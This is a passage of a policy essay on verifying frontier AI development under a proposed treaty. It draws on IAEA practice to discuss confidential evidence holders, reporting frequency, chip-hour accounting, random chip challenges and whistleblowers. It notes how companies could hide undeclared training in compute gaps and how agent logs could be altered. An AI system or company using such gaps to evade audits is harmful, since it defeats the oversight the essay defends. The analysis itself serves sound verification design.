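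Scher and colleagues propose this because the two powers do not trust each other or an international staff, so each wants to check the evidence for itself. The treaty would also stop frontier development, which should make many of the secrets less valuable, and they list leaks of sensitive information among its risks. But while companies are still racing, the same rule would give the American and Chinese governments the research plans of each other's developers, which neither government would be likely to accept.

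*Article IX* of the treaty version on the If Anyone Builds It website is somewhat better on this point, because it places auditors from the treaty's own organisation inside high-risk companies. In the 2025 paper, the auditors come from the United States and China. Both versions ask for reports to the governing council that keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. This principle is sound, but someone still has to decide how much can be kept confidential.

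A holder that worked during a race would do better to give governments its findings but not the underlying records. It should also expect the findings to leak, as the IAEA's Board reports do, and write each one on the assumption that a competitor will read it. Governments may object that they cannot act on evidence they have not seen. Each could nominate a few experts to read the records at the companies and tell it whether the findings are justified. Those experts would have divided loyalties, as the IAEA's seconded staff do, but they would not take any documents away with them.

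### Reports that come too late

The IAEA draws its conclusions about states roughly once a year, which would be too slow for AI. An annual report could have missed the whole rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research between February and August 2026.

The Agency does receive some information much faster. Krawec notes that states can volunteer extra reports quarterly or monthly, and some plant operators send data daily. Scher and colleagues propose that countries update their registers of AI chips at least every 90 days. Quarterly declarations therefore seem feasible, and would have revealed Anthropic's rise while it was still under way.

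Evidence of automated AI research might still come too late. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures describe automation that has already happened. A company might automate almost everything except the choice of research direction and see little acceleration, because the work still had to wait for people. Automating that last step could then speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing the measures. Brundage is unsure how fast dangerous changes in AI could happen, but thinks it plausible that some could take only hours or even less.

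Scheduled reports would come too late for a change that takes hours. Companies could be required to report certain events immediately, such as letting agents start large training runs without human approval. A report could be one line long and reveal no method. Collecting data more often would also shorten the delay, but a thief would learn much more from daily figures than from quarterly ones. The holder might therefore collect fingerprints of the logs every day and ask to see the logs themselves only when it had a reason.

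### Declarations that are false

A company might understate its automation because it fears regulation, as Chan and colleagues point out, or exaggerate it to impress investors. Rost's argument that AI has nothing to count applies more to tests of what a model could do than to records of what it did. Automated research leaves logs and uses computing power, and an inspector can measure at least the computing power.

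Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips, which can provide 216 million chip-hours over a 90-day quarter. If the company accounts for 200 million, the missing 16 million equal the output of about 7,400 chips running all quarter. Some chips will have been idle or under repair, but the company would have to explain the gap, much as a plant operator has to explain missing uranium.

Belfield describes a way to look for such gaps without learning what anyone's chips are computing. An auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run.

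This accounting would be better at catching large training runs than new ideas. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each took fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. A company could hide thousands of such experiments in a gap of 7,400 chips. Chip-hours also don't show whether a person or an agent was in charge of the work.

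The holder would therefore need other sources. Krawec recommends copying the Agency's practice of comparing states' declarations with inspectors' findings and outside information. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that the company is doing no banned research. For an evidence holder, these employees could instead vouch for the declared figures, so that a false declaration would require more people to lie.

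Whistleblowers are useful for the same reason, but they complicate the secrecy rules. Scher and colleagues' draft would cancel any non-disclosure agreement that stopped an employee from reporting a violation. The holder would have to keep the company's secrets confidential while also hiding the employee's identity from the company. The accused would have trouble answering evidence it could not see, as with the intelligence tips that the Agency receives.

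These methods depend on people who know what the company is doing, and automation may leave fewer of them. If agents did nearly all the research, perhaps a dozen employees would know that a declaration was false, and they might have the most to gain from it. The agents' records could partly make up for having fewer such people. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems leave much more detailed traces of their work than people do, and that continuous monitoring is more acceptable for agents than for employees. The company would still control those traces, so the holder would need fingerprints of them before anyone had a reason to change them.
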